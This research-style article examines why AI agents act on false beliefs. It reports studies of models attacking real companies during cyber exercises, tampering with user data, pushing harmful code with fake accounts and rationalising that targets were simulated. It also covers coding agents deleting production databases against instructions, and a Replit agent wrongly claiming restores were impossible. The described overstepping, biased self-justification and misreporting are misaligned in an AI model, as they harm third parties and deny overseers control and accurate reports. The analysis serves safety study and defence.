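- Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs of one exercise, attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it downloaded and changed user data.
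- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried to give up, but the command for giving up did not work. It then broke into a third party's machine.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) described the first three incidents. According to this account, the models falsely believed that everything they could reach belonged to the exercise, a belief that the prompt arguably made reasonable. Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". If that is right, the models simply had a false causal model, in which their actions would affect only simulated systems. The remedy would be to seal the test environment and correct the prompt.

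The July account already included details that did not fit this explanation well. Early in its run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package would not be okay on the real internet. It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' date was in 2026 and partly because it did not recognize the real organizations that vouched for the websites' identity. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), an interim report of August 31, named biased reasoning and recklessness as the likely failures but left open how much the models had known.

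The full assessment, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), followed on September 9. It defines biased reasoning as interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justify the model's own actions, and recklessness as a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm. It acknowledges that the July account should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they had said, and explains that the company had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The new conclusions are based on experiments with the first three incidents. The fourth was found in August, in records that an earlier search had missed, and has had only a preliminary assessment.

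A model can misread evidence through biased reasoning and still sincerely believe its conclusion. Anthropic found no sign that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being dishonest. A reckless model, by contrast, goes ahead even though it thinks real harm is possible. Investigators therefore have to ask whether a model believed what it said, how it came to believe it, and whether it would have acted differently without that belief.

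### Reading the stated reasoning

These models write out their reasoning before each action, so the record of a run is the natural place to start. Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions in its run and reached the real internet at about the thirtieth. From then on, it mostly called its surroundings a simulation in its reasoning. At one point it remarked that the protection against automated sign-ups seemed like the real internet, but one action later it was fairly confident that the internet was simulated. When security companies' scanners installed its package, it took the scanners for scripted actors. It never tested systematically whether the internet was real.

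In five places, Mythos 5 responded to signs that a system was real by noting that its next step would work whether or not it was. These remarks could mean that it did not care whether the system was real, but they are weak evidence of indifference to harm because none of the five steps was itself harmful.

The early version of Opus 4.6, by contrast, never described the environment as simulated in its reasoning, but it treated the machines it attacked as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning passages. It considered that the machines might belong to someone unconnected with the exercise in only 1% of passages, all close together.

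Reading a model's reasoning takes little effort and shows what the model had noticed. But models do not write down everything that influences their actions, so when the reasoning mentions no doubt, a reader cannot tell whether the model had none or left it out. Stated reasoning can also mislead an automated monitor, which may accept the model's claim that nothing real is at stake.

### Asking follow-up questions

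A researcher can also cut the record at a chosen point, insert a question as if a person had interrupted the run, and see how the model answers. Anthropic did this at points throughout the record of Mythos 5's run, asking the model whether its actions might affect real systems.

| Part of the run | Answers acknowledging real-world effects |
|---|---|
| Shortly after the model settled on its plan (about action 70) | Up to about 88% |
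| Until about action 170 | About 60% |
| About action 250 | About 15% |
| After the first summary (about action 870), including publication of the package | Close to 0% |
| After the second summary (about action 1,690) | About 40%, then about 30% |

At each summary, the system replaced the long record of the run with a shorter account, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text. The jump after the second summary suggests that the answers depended heavily on the text the model could see. The long decline before that is harder to defend, because signs of a real internet kept arriving, and a model that weighed them fairly should not have become surer that nothing was real.

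The answers also changed with factors that have no bearing on whether the internet is real. When the researchers described the question as a private note that no operator would read, acknowledgements rose from 13% to 27%. Acknowledgements were slightly less common just after a dangerous action (13%) than after other actions (17%), but the gap is too small to support a firm conclusion.

When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it took the admission back and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it first put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When the researchers asked why it was going ahead anyway, it lowered the figure to 1 or 2% at most, although their question contained no new evidence about the target.

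The main weakness of this method is that the wording of a question affects the answer. An open question such as "What's going on?" often produced a different reply from a pointed one about the internet. A question can also make the model work something out for the first time. Opus 4.7 said yes in 75% of samples when asked whether it had permission to attack the real company. When it was then asked who had granted this permission, and whether it covered a real company's live system, it conceded every time that it had none. It may have already known this, realized it only when asked, or agreed with a question that implied the answer.

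### Showing the evidence out of context

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognize a real system by showing separate copies of the model the outputs that the original had received during the run, one at a time and without the rest of the record. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. In its original reasoning, the model had clearly labeled only 1% as real, described 72% as part of the simulation, and not addressed the question for the other 27%. In the number games, confirmation bias appeared mainly in the tests that models chose, but here the model misread contrary evidence it already had.

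For the internal research model, the researchers used only evidence from when the model was working out whether the internet was real. Copies of the model judged that 66% of this evidence pointed to a real internet. The original had read 31% that way, 38% as signs of a simulation and 24% as ambiguous. The gap is smaller than for Mythos 5, partly because this model was discussing the question, which Mythos 5 hardly ever did.

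Unlike the copies, however, the original had a prompt saying that there was no internet access. A model that trusts its prompt is right to demand strong evidence before it concludes otherwise. The calculation is the same as for the agent that was 99% sure the coin was on the right. If the model starts out 99% sure that it is in a simulation, and each independent output is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, the real internet becomes the better guess only at the seventh output. The copies judged far more than seven outputs to be real, so initial trust in the prompt excuses Mythos 5 only for the first part of its run.

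The calculation is too strict in one respect, because the outputs are not independent. A model that has concluded it is in a very elaborate simulation will expect realistic outputs, so each additional one is only weak evidence against the simulation. Anthropic had pointed out in July that such exercises often include realistic details. But this would explain why a belief stays level, not why Mythos 5's acknowledgements of possible harm fell. A fairer test would also give the copies the original prompt and measure how much of the gap remains.

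### Editing the evidence and running the model again

Resampling shows what the model does, whereas the methods so far compare statements with other statements. The researchers return to a chosen point in the record, edit what the model has just seen, and rerun it from there many times. This is a counterfactual test of whether the model's belief about its surroundings causes the behavior.

Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from action 58, when it was still exploring what it could reach, and from action 67, when it was about to commit to publishing the package. Anthropic added signs of a real system, such as genuine certificate details, to some reruns and signs of a fake one to others. At action 67, the signs of a real system raised the share of reruns in which the model said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its permitted environment stayed near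 45%. At action 58, the model acted outside that environment in roughly 74% to 89% of reruns, and the signs again had no clear effect. In one rerun, the model reasoned that it was looking at either the real package index or a very complete simulation, and that it would proceed either way.

In another version, the researchers added a line to the latest output saying that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. Mythos 5 then never published the package by its original route. In 22% of these reruns, it looked for a simulated place to publish it instead.

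So the model's belief did affect what it did, because a model indifferent to real harm would have carried on after the explicit line too. But it stopped only when it was nearly certain that the harm would be real. This is good evidence of recklessness, although "the target may be real" could express a 10% chance or a 90% chance, and the experiment does not show which Mythos 5 had in mind. Asking the model for a probability in every rerun and comparing it with what the model then did would show how the two are related, but not how much doubt ought to stop an agent.

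Edited records have weaknesses of their own. The added lines may look artificial, and when a rerun lasts several turns, another model has to invent the outside systems' replies. A rerun also begins with everything the model had already done, so the model may continue a harmful plan just because it is under way. Other language models graded most of the results. Anthropic therefore trusts comparisons between conditions more than the absolute rates.

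### Reminders and a way to stop

To test how much an existing course of action matters, the researchers inserted a reminder that the model must interact only with the systems named in the task. They varied the number of turns the model took between this reminder and a harmful action in the record.

| Turns between the reminder and the action | Reruns in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
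| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The reminder contained no information about whether the internet was real, so a change in that belief is unlikely to explain why the reminder's effect faded. After only a few turns of its own activity, the model often no longer followed an instruction it would nearly always have obeyed at once. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect, found the same pattern in the other two incidents, and suspects it also contributed to the biased reading of evidence. On that view, the model's continued activity influenced its belief in the simulation, rather than the other way round.

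The original prompts made things worse because they were worded as a claim, "You do not have internet access". Once the claim turned out to be false, the models had no instruction to follow. Anthropic now advises testers to write an instruction instead, such as "You should not access the internet", which still applies if a connection exists.

Some of the models would also have stopped if they could. The researchers reran the internal research model with an added rule that it could end the task, without penalty, if a fault in the environment made the task impossible and it gave a valid reason. The model gave up within four turns every time when the rerun began at the loss of its target, and within ten turns 40% of the time when it began at the later point where the model was debating whether the internet was real. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times in the actual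 incident. This is evidence against the models wanting to attack for its own sake, although the added rule described the research model's situation so closely that a high rate of giving up is unsurprising.

### Looking at the internal activity

If a model's words and actions don't match, its internal activity might show which reflects its belief. Anthropic used two tools for this. A natural language autoencoder turns the network's activity at one point into a paragraph of ordinary text. The template lens measures how closely that activity resembles the activity that usually comes before a given word.

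When Mythos 5 described its environment as simulated, the template lens found activity associated with words like "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of text positions, against 8.2% in comparable passages. For 44 of the 234 actions where the model's reasoning referred to a simulation (19%), the autoencoder produced descriptions along the lines of "this is real". Of 2,430 answers in which the model called its actions harmless, there were 103 (4%) for which the autoencoder repeatedly produced descriptions of the model rationalizing, such as building a justification for continuing.

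These effects are small, and each could appear even if the model did not know the systems were real. An autoencoder's output can be fabricated. A model that argues that it is in a simulation and then continues is producing a justification for continuing, whether or not it believes the argument. The results support the same conclusion as the follow-up questions, so Anthropic calls them weakly suggestive, but they could not establish on their own that the model knew the systems were real.

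For the internal research model, similar signals appeared in 10 of 210 answers in which it said it would not act against a real target and then carried on anyway. The researchers found no reliable signal in answers where it accepted that the target was real and stopped. The comparison is helpful because both groups of answers concern the same question, but ten answers is a very small sample.

### Three models and three different mistakes

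The internal research model took its uncertainty much more seriously than Mythos 5 did. After its target disappeared, it wrote about 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) while running experiments to find out whether the internet was real. Genuine certificates suggested that it was, but a missing public file and some implausibly fast replies suggested otherwise. The model wrongly concluded that it was in a sealed replica of the whole internet, and it reached the same conclusion in 75% of reruns of this period. It then mistook neighboring machines for other competitors' targets. When questioned afterward, it always admitted at least some bias.

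Much later, it recognized the name of a real company and stopped attacking it. In July, this looked like the behavior one would want. But when Anthropic reran the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every stretch of ten actions gave it a fresh and independent chance of 5.5%, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time:

1 − (1 − 0.055)^10 ≈ 0.43

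If the chances are not independent, a model that doesn't stop early may never stop. The researchers could not tell which is the case.

The model's beliefs influenced whether it stopped. It never stopped when the researchers replaced the real company name with a made-up one. It always stopped when they began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, and never when the statement said that the internet was simulated. In other reruns, they showed it only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, and it left the real targets alone but always looked for simulated ones. Because it was still trying to finish the task, it would have kept risking the same mistake.

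Opus 4.7 was not wrong about whether its target was real. It said so in its reasoning and in 89% of its answers. Its mistake concerned permission. It assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it could reach the company's website from the exercise network and the name matched, and it questioned this in only 1.5% of reruns. Resampling shows how much depended on the assumption:

| What the researchers added | Reruns in which Opus 4.7 engaged the real system |
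|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A registration record showing a long-established business | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access is not permitted | 23% |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Even the 23% consisted almost entirely of reading pages or data, without trying to change anything. This is how an agent should respond if it believes it has permission and then learns that it does not. However, when the researchers asked Opus 4.7 to divide its confidence among three explanations, it gave an average of 25% to the company being real and unconnected to the exercise. Attacking at those odds is reckless even by the model's own estimate.

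Without experiments on each model, one could easily have concluded that all three thought it was an exercise. A warning that the internet was real would not have helped Opus 4.7, which already knew that.

### A second investigation

In a separate incident, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model acted beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it tried to get harmful code into a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it.

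Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, went back to the point just before this attack and edited Mythos 5's summary of its earlier work. Each edit added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four edits, the model said more often than not, when asked, that continuing would be harmful and out of scope. But when it resumed the task instead of being questioned, it continued the attack in every sample, even with 16 edits. With an added section that explicitly told it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

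This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that one unambiguous line stopped the original action completely. The position of the information may explain the difference. That line was in the latest output, while the edits were in a summary of past work, and the experiment with reminders suggests that Mythos 5 gives much more weight to recent text. The two experiments also used different incidents, so this explanation remains a guess.

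Järviniemi and colleagues also collected the reasons models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent from a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, although human programmers use such assistants too. Mythos 5 gave more invalid reasons than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability does not explain them. Every clearly invalid reason favored the conclusion that allowed the task to continue. This pattern is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because the maintainer was real and it is easier to find valid reasons for a true conclusion. A matching test with a simulated maintainer would show whether the model ever errs in the cautious direction.

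### Whether newer models do better

Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the stated scope. It measured how often models took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than they would be in an ordinary exercise, because the model running the simulation was trying to provoke misconduct.

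In every run with severe harm, the model had said that the environment, or at least the people in it, was fake. The model was right in the replication, which was a simulation. But an agent that correctly recognizes a simulation and one that talks itself into believing it is in one produce the same record here. The replication therefore measures how willing models are to act on such a belief, but cannot show whether they had good reasons for it.

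A model may also behave well because it suspects that it is being tested. In 100 simulated scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. The possibility of an alignment test appeared in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2% of runs, but much more often in the reasoning of the newer Anthropic models. Those models may have held back because they suspected a test, so the researchers are not confident that better alignment explains the improvement.

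### The critics' case

Critics of the July account objected that a model's stated reasoning is a poor guide to its beliefs, and that the company had not tested whether changing the evidence would stop the attacks. They also objected to treating the internal research model's decision to stop as a sign of progress, since the three models had faced different situations. The September assessment largely supports the critics on both points.

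Some of them also doubted that sincerity is the right thing to look for. If training rewards both finishing the task and reasoning that looks acceptable, a model may come to believe whatever allows it to do both. Tools that read its internal activity might then correctly detect a sincere belief that it is in a simulation, but the model would be just as dangerous as one that only claimed to believe this. Checking for sincerity is therefore not enough, but it is still useful, because whether a model acts on its beliefs determines whether it will respond to a correction.

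Others see the models' beliefs as secondary. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American (*AI agents went rogue again*) that the year's incidents at several companies involved different failures but shared a lack of monitoring. Anthropic still thinks its four incidents would not have occurred in a properly sealed environment. Neither point contradicts the September findings, since a sealed environment would have limited the harm without improving the models' reasoning.

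Most of the evidence comes from the company that trained the models. AISI's study is a partial check on that evidence, though its team worked closely with Anthropic and examined a different incident. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff. It does not appear to have published its findings as of early December 2026.

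### What a sincere false belief would look like

No single result can establish that an agent believes what it says, but a sincere false belief predicts a distinctive pattern across the tests.

| Test | Result expected from a sincere false belief |
|---|---|
| Evidence out of context | Copies that receive the same prompt read the evidence much as the original did |
| Repeated questions | Doubt grows as contrary evidence arrives, and the answer does not depend on who will read it |
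| Edited evidence | The likelier the agent thinks real harm is, the less often it acts |
| Clear correction | The agent stops, does not look for another excuse, and still holds back many turns later |
| Reversed case | The agent mistakes a simulation for the real thing about as readily as the reverse |
| Internal activity | No sign that the agent represents the target as real while calling it simulated |

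Mythos 5 fits this pattern worst. Its doubts shrank as the evidence grew, and raising them did not change its behavior. The internal research model comes closer, because it always stopped once it stated in its reasoning that the target was real. Opus 4.7 comes closest on permission, where its behavior followed the evidence, but it never looked for that evidence itself.

The first row needs separate attention because an agent could fit all the others and still have read the evidence more favorably to its plan than a fresh copy would. Such an agent would believe what it says. Correcting that belief would stop the current attack, but the same bias could produce another convenient belief in the next task.

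## Deciding when an agent must check before it acts

No operator can correct every false belief in advance, especially if the agent keeps forming new ones as it works. The agent therefore has to check its beliefs before it takes some actions. A check is more useful when the belief is more likely to be false and when the action would do more damage if it were.

### What a check is worth

Suppose an agent wants to delete a storage volume that it believes holds only test data. Deleting the volume gains B if the belief is true and costs H if it is false. If p is the probability that the belief is false, deleting the volume yields on average

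(1 − p) · B − p · H

Doing nothing yields zero, so the agent should delete the volume without checking only if

p < B / (B + H)

When the possible loss is 100 times the gain, this threshold is 1/101, or about 1%.

Now suppose the agent can run a check that always reveals the truth but reduces its net benefit by c. It will then delete the volume only if the belief is true, for an average net benefit of (1 − p) · B − c. The check is worth running if c is less than both p · H, the expected loss from deleting without checking, and (1 − p) · B, the expected gain the agent would give up by doing nothing. The table uses B = 1, H = 100 and c = 0.2.

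| Probability that the belief is false | Average result of deleting | Average result of checking first | Most the check is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | +0.90 | +0.80 | 0.10 |
| 1% | −0.01 | +0.79 | 0.99 |
| 5% | −4.05 | +0.75 | 0.95 |
| 20% | −19.2 | +0.60 | 0.80 |

Suppose an action gains 1 if the agent's causal belief is true and loses 100 if it is false, and a check would show which. An agent that puts the probability p of a false belief at 5% should check if doing so reduces its gain by less than 0.95. An agent that puts p at 0.1% skips any check that would reduce its gain by more than 0.1, and expects to gain about 0.9 by acting without one. If such beliefs are in fact false 20% of the time, it loses 19.2 on average.

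An agent that is confident in a false belief therefore has no motive to check it, as happened with the cache agent, so a rule for checking can't rest on the agent's confidence alone. The operator could instead use the share of similar beliefs that have turned out false, but this requires a long record. Even if the agent has been right all 300 times, the operator can only be 95% confident that its error rate is below 1%.

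The check also has to be very accurate. If 20% of the beliefs are false and the check misses one false belief in ten, the agent will delete real data 2% of the time. The average result is 0.8 − 0.02 × 100 = −1.2, even with no penalty for running the check. With these numbers, using the check is better than leaving the volume alone only if it catches more than 96% of false beliefs.

### How well agents predict their own success

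An agent's confidence would be a better guide if it were well calibrated, meaning that things it calls 90% likely happen about 90% of the time. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested calibration on 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which typically require changes to several files. One agent attempted each task, and other agents built on the same model estimated its chance of success. These other agents gave estimates during the work and after reading the finished code, but could not run the code.

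| Model | Estimate a quarter of the way through | Halfway | Three quarters | After the work | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 27% |

The estimates of success made after the work were all far too high. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or more, while only 11% of those for successful tasks were below 30%. Claude's estimates fell sharply during the work, but the drop did not help to identify failures because it was slightly larger on tasks that succeeded.

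In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap on long research tasks. Five open-weight models searched the web to answer hard questions and reported their confidence at every step. Halfway through, their average confidence was 77%, but only 31% of the runs succeeded. Confidence at that point was also a poor predictor of which runs would succeed. Given one successful run and one failed run, the successful one had the higher confidence only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. By the end of the run, this figure rose to 85%.

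Li and colleagues attribute the late improvement to changes of direction. On one set of questions, the agent changed direction at least once in 87% of runs and 8.5 times per run on average, so an early confidence score often referred to a line of search that the agent later dropped. They recommend letting the agent finish and restarting it if its final confidence is low, which worked better in their tests than interrupting it midway. But more than half of the failed runs still ended with a confidence of 80% or more.

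Restarting works well for research tasks because searching and reading leave nothing to undo, but an agent that deletes data halfway through a task needs the warning before the deletion. On command-line tasks, where actions have lasting effects, confidence at the halfway point separated successes from failures 66% to 78% of the time, depending on the model. This is better than the result on research tasks, but far from good enough for an action whose threshold is 1%.

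These studies measured agents' confidence in whole tasks, most of which ended in failure. They did not measure an agent's confidence in a single belief, such as that a volume held only test data. The strongest models of late 2026 may be better calibrated, but 100 tasks are too few to distinguish an error rate of 0.1% from one of 1%, and that difference determines whether an agent should delete something without checking.

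Reviewing agents can give more realistic estimates when told to look for bugs first. When Kaddour and colleagues tried this, the average gap between stated and actual success rates fell from 42 to 30 percentage points for GPT and from 37 to 24 for Claude. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a small code change an 85% chance of being correct, but the change failed. The bug-hunting reviewer had given it 25% after noticing that another part of the program would still leave out the new information.

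This review cost $0.52 per task instead of $0.23. For GPT, the review lowered confidence by about the same amount on successes and failures, so rescaling the ordinary estimates would have worked better. For Claude and Gemini, confidence fell more on failures, but the difference could be due to chance.

Developers can also train for calibration. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) describes a separate program that estimates a run's chance of success from its entire record. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewards an agent when the confidence it states at each step matches the eventual result, and reports that this turned a weak agent's confidence into a reliable early signal. Both methods learn from recorded outcomes, so they will learn little about disasters that almost never appear in the records.

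### Data lost on a guess

On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental businesses. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was working in a test copy of the system (the staging environment) when it ran into a mismatched credential. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send one command to Railway, the company that hosted the data. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it also allowed deletions.

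When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only" and had not checked whether other environments used the same volume. An explanation given afterward is weak evidence of what the agent believed at the time, but this one fits what it did. The agent could have quickly looked up which environments used the volume, or asked Crane.

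The next morning, the rental businesses had no record of the customers who came to collect cars. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped the businesses reconstruct newer bookings from payments, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data, as its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab reports in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

The best-known earlier case is less clearly an example of a false causal model. In July 2025, an agent made by Replit deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives (Fortune, 2025), although Jason Lemkin, the entrepreneur testing it, had ordered a freeze on all changes. The agent later wrote that it had panicked when its queries returned nothing. The freeze prohibited the deletion even if the agent had a false model of the database.

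The agent then made a false causal claim. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), it told Lemkin that restoring an earlier version was impossible because it had destroyed them all. Lemkin tried anyway, and the restore worked. It isn't clear whether the agent believed its claim, but if Lemkin had accepted it without checking, he might have lost the data for good.

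Some mistaken assumptions are much simpler. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, Google's Gemini CLI, another coding tool, tried to create a folder and failed. It then moved a user's files as if the folder existed, overwriting all but one. Listing the folder's contents first would have exposed the error.

In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 deleted some users' files while trying to set up a temporary folder. According to an OpenAI engineer quoted by Willison (2026), the model tried to redirect $HOME, the variable that normally points to the user's own files, to the temporary folder, and then deleted the real home folder by mistake. This mostly happened when users had given the model full access without an isolated environment or automatic review. Printing the path first would have shown which folder the model was about to delete.

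Better models reduce this risk but do not remove the need for checks. OpenAI reports that the later GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. These flags cover much more than deletions. If the rate of mistaken deletions also halved, the expected loss would halve, but a one-second lookup would still be worthwhile before deleting a company's database.

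### Rules that do not depend on the agent's confidence

The simplest rule is to require a check before certain kinds of action, such as deleting data, publishing software or sending money, however sure the agent is. The system that carries out the action has to enforce the rule. Crane's project instructions prohibited destructive commands that nobody had asked for, and the agent ignored them. Railway's website gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the agent bypassed this by sending its command directly to Railway's servers. Crane proposes a confirmation that the agent cannot complete by itself, for instance by text message or email.

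Such checks take time. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, reports that some programmers let agents act without asking permission partly for this reason. One engineer, Alexey Grigorev, lost a live website and its database after a setup mistake on a new laptop led his agent to treat the real system as safe to delete. He later wrote that he had removed the safety checks by letting the agent both make and carry out the changes.

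Requiring a check before every action would also be wasteful. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions and one of them rests on a false belief. If each check costs 0.2, checking them all costs 200, which is worthwhile to prevent a loss of 10,000 but not a loss of 100. Operators should therefore sort actions by the damage they could do and keep the list of mandatory checks short.

Another approach is to reduce the damage a mistake causes. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended the 48-hour undo period to commands sent directly to its servers. If an undo period reduces H from 100 to 2, the threshold rises from 1% to 33%. An agent that is wrong 20% of the time would then gain 0.4 on average by deleting without a check, instead of losing 19.2. This works however confident the agent is, but somebody has to notice the mistake before the undo period ends. It doesn't help with actions that take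 effect outside the system, such as a payment or a published package that others have already installed.

When a check is necessary, the evidence should come from outside the agent's reasoning. A list of the environments that use a volume, a folder's actual contents or an answer from the volume's owner can show that the agent is wrong. A second model may share the first one's error. Kaddour and colleagues' three models agreed in 87% of cases, before the work began, on whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those agreements were right. In one of the GPT-5.6 cases, described in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, the agent that reportedly deleted the home folder was a reviewer.

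Some agents plan by imagining a future state and then working out how to reach it. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, 2025) found that most such agents accept these targets without checking whether they are possible. Some imagined states can never occur, and others cannot be reached from the agent's current state. An agent may therefore behave erratically as it pursues a place or object that does not exist.

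Zhao's remedy is an evaluator that learns to estimate whether the agent can reach a target and rejects targets it judges unreachable. This significantly improved several kinds of planning agents. Because the evaluator is separate from the component that proposes targets, an impossible target no longer goes straight into a plan. The evaluator's training data must include impossible targets, not only ones the agent has reached. The evaluator also needs extra computation, and if it rejects a reachable target, the agent loses a good plan.

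This kind of check could have helped Gemini CLI, which tried to move files into a folder that did not exist. It would not have prevented the deletion of PocketOS's database, because deleting the volume was possible. An agent that can destroy things also needs to estimate what else will change when it reaches its target.

### When the agent knows the consequences

Some AI safety researchers think the main problem is often that an agent knows what an action would do but ignores this when deciding, rather than that it has false beliefs. They say such an agent lacks consequence salience, which is how much an action's later effects influence the choice. They suspect that training is responsible, because a training task usually ends when the agent's work is graded, so the agent never experiences what would follow in real life, such as an investigation or a morning without bookings.

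The formula for the threshold shows how this differs from overconfidence. If the agent counts only a fraction w of the harm, it will act whenever

p < B / (B + w · H)

With H = 100, an agent that gives the harm a weight of w = 0.01 has a threshold of 50% instead of 1%. It can be perfectly calibrated and still delete a volume that it thinks has a 40% chance of holding real data. An agent that gives the harm its full weight but wrongly estimates p at 0.1% will delete the same volume.

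The 2026 security incidents give this diagnosis some support. Claude Opus 4.7 usually went ahead despite estimating a 25% chance that its target was a real company outside the exercise. If it based its choice on that estimate, going ahead made sense only if the harm counted for less than three times the benefit. Claude Mythos 5 kept going when it thought its target might be real, but it gave the harm some weight, since it dropped its original plan when a line of output explicitly identified the target as real.

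The diagnosis fits some of the data losses less well. GPT-5.6 apparently deleted the wrong folder by mistake, and nothing suggests that it foresaw the loss. The PocketOS agent listed the rules it had broken, but only after Crane asked. It evidently knew the rules, but that doesn't show that it had predicted what the deletion would destroy.

A tester could distinguish these possibilities by returning to the moment just before the deletion, giving separate copies of the model the same record, and asking them what the command would affect. If the copies don't mention the real data, the agent probably lacked the knowledge. If they do, the tester can add their answer to the record and let the agent resume. If the agent then stops before deleting the data, it had failed to use what it could have worked out. If it still deletes the data, it is giving the harm too little weight.

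An agent of the last kind may read the result of a required check and go ahead anyway, so the check alone will not make it safe. Reminding it of its scope right before the action and allowing it to abandon the task can help, but the effect of a reminder fades within a few turns. For irreversible actions, the result of the check should therefore directly determine whether the action can proceed. If the check shows that a live system uses the volume, the server should refuse to delete it until a person approves.

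## Correcting a false causal model through training

A mandatory check can stop a harmful action, but it leaves the agent's false causal model in place, so the agent is likely to propose the same action again. Retraining can remove the error if it supplies something the original training lacked. Which method to use depends mostly on whether the developer has an expert or a score to judge the agent by, control over the environment, records from several sources, or only new situations without rewards. If the task does not require the input that misleads the agent, deleting that input is simpler than any of these methods.

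### Searching for the right inputs

De Haan and colleagues developed a method for clones that rely on the wrong inputs. A mask G is a list of ones and zeros that determines which of a policy's n inputs it receives. They train one network under randomly drawn masks, so that it learns to imitate the expert as well as it can from any subset of the inputs. The training loss is

E_G [ ℓ( f(X ⊙ G, G), A ) ]

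X is the inputs, A is the expert's action and f is the network. ⊙ multiplies each input by its one or zero in the mask G, ℓ measures the error in the predicted action, and E_G is the average over all 2ⁿ masks. The network also receives G because otherwise it could not distinguish a masked input from one whose value is zero.

The demonstrations can't show which mask is right, since a mask that lets the brake light through predicts the driver very well. The developer therefore has to let the policy act. In each episode, the developer draws a mask, runs the policy with it and records the total reward R. A linear regression then fits the rewards to the masks tried so far:

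R ≈ w₁G₁ + … + wₙGₙ + b

The next mask includes input i with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−wᵢ/τ)), where a larger τ means more experimentation. At the end, the developer keeps the inputs with positive weights.

Suppose a driving policy has three inputs: the view of the road, the car's speed and the brake light. One episode with each of the eight masks gives these scores:

| Inputs | Score without the light | Score with the light |
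|---|---|---|
| Neither road nor speed | 10 | 5 |
| Speed | 20 | 5 |
| Road | 60 | 20 |
| Road and speed | 90 | 30 |

The policy averages 50 with the road as an input and 10 without it, so the road's weight is +40. The same calculation gives +12.5 for speed and −30 for the light. With τ = 10, the next mask has a 98% chance of including the road, a 78% chance of including speed and a 5% chance of including the light. The search ends with road and speed, the best row in the table.

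With three inputs, the developer could try every mask, but 30 inputs have over a billion masks. The regression has only 31 numbers to estimate for 30 inputs because it assumes that each input adds a fixed amount to the score. It may therefore reject an input that helps only in combination with another.

On MountainCar and Hopper, the search found the true causes of the expert's actions. After tens of episodes, its reward approached that of clones trained without the misleading previous action. GAIL, which also learns by acting in the environment, needed about 1,500 episodes on Hopper to do as well. For the Atari games, de Haan and colleagues first compressed each screen into 30 or 50 numbers. In Pong and UpNDown, the search then matched clones trained on compressed screens without the misleading symbol. In Enduro, it improved on the clone trained with the symbol.

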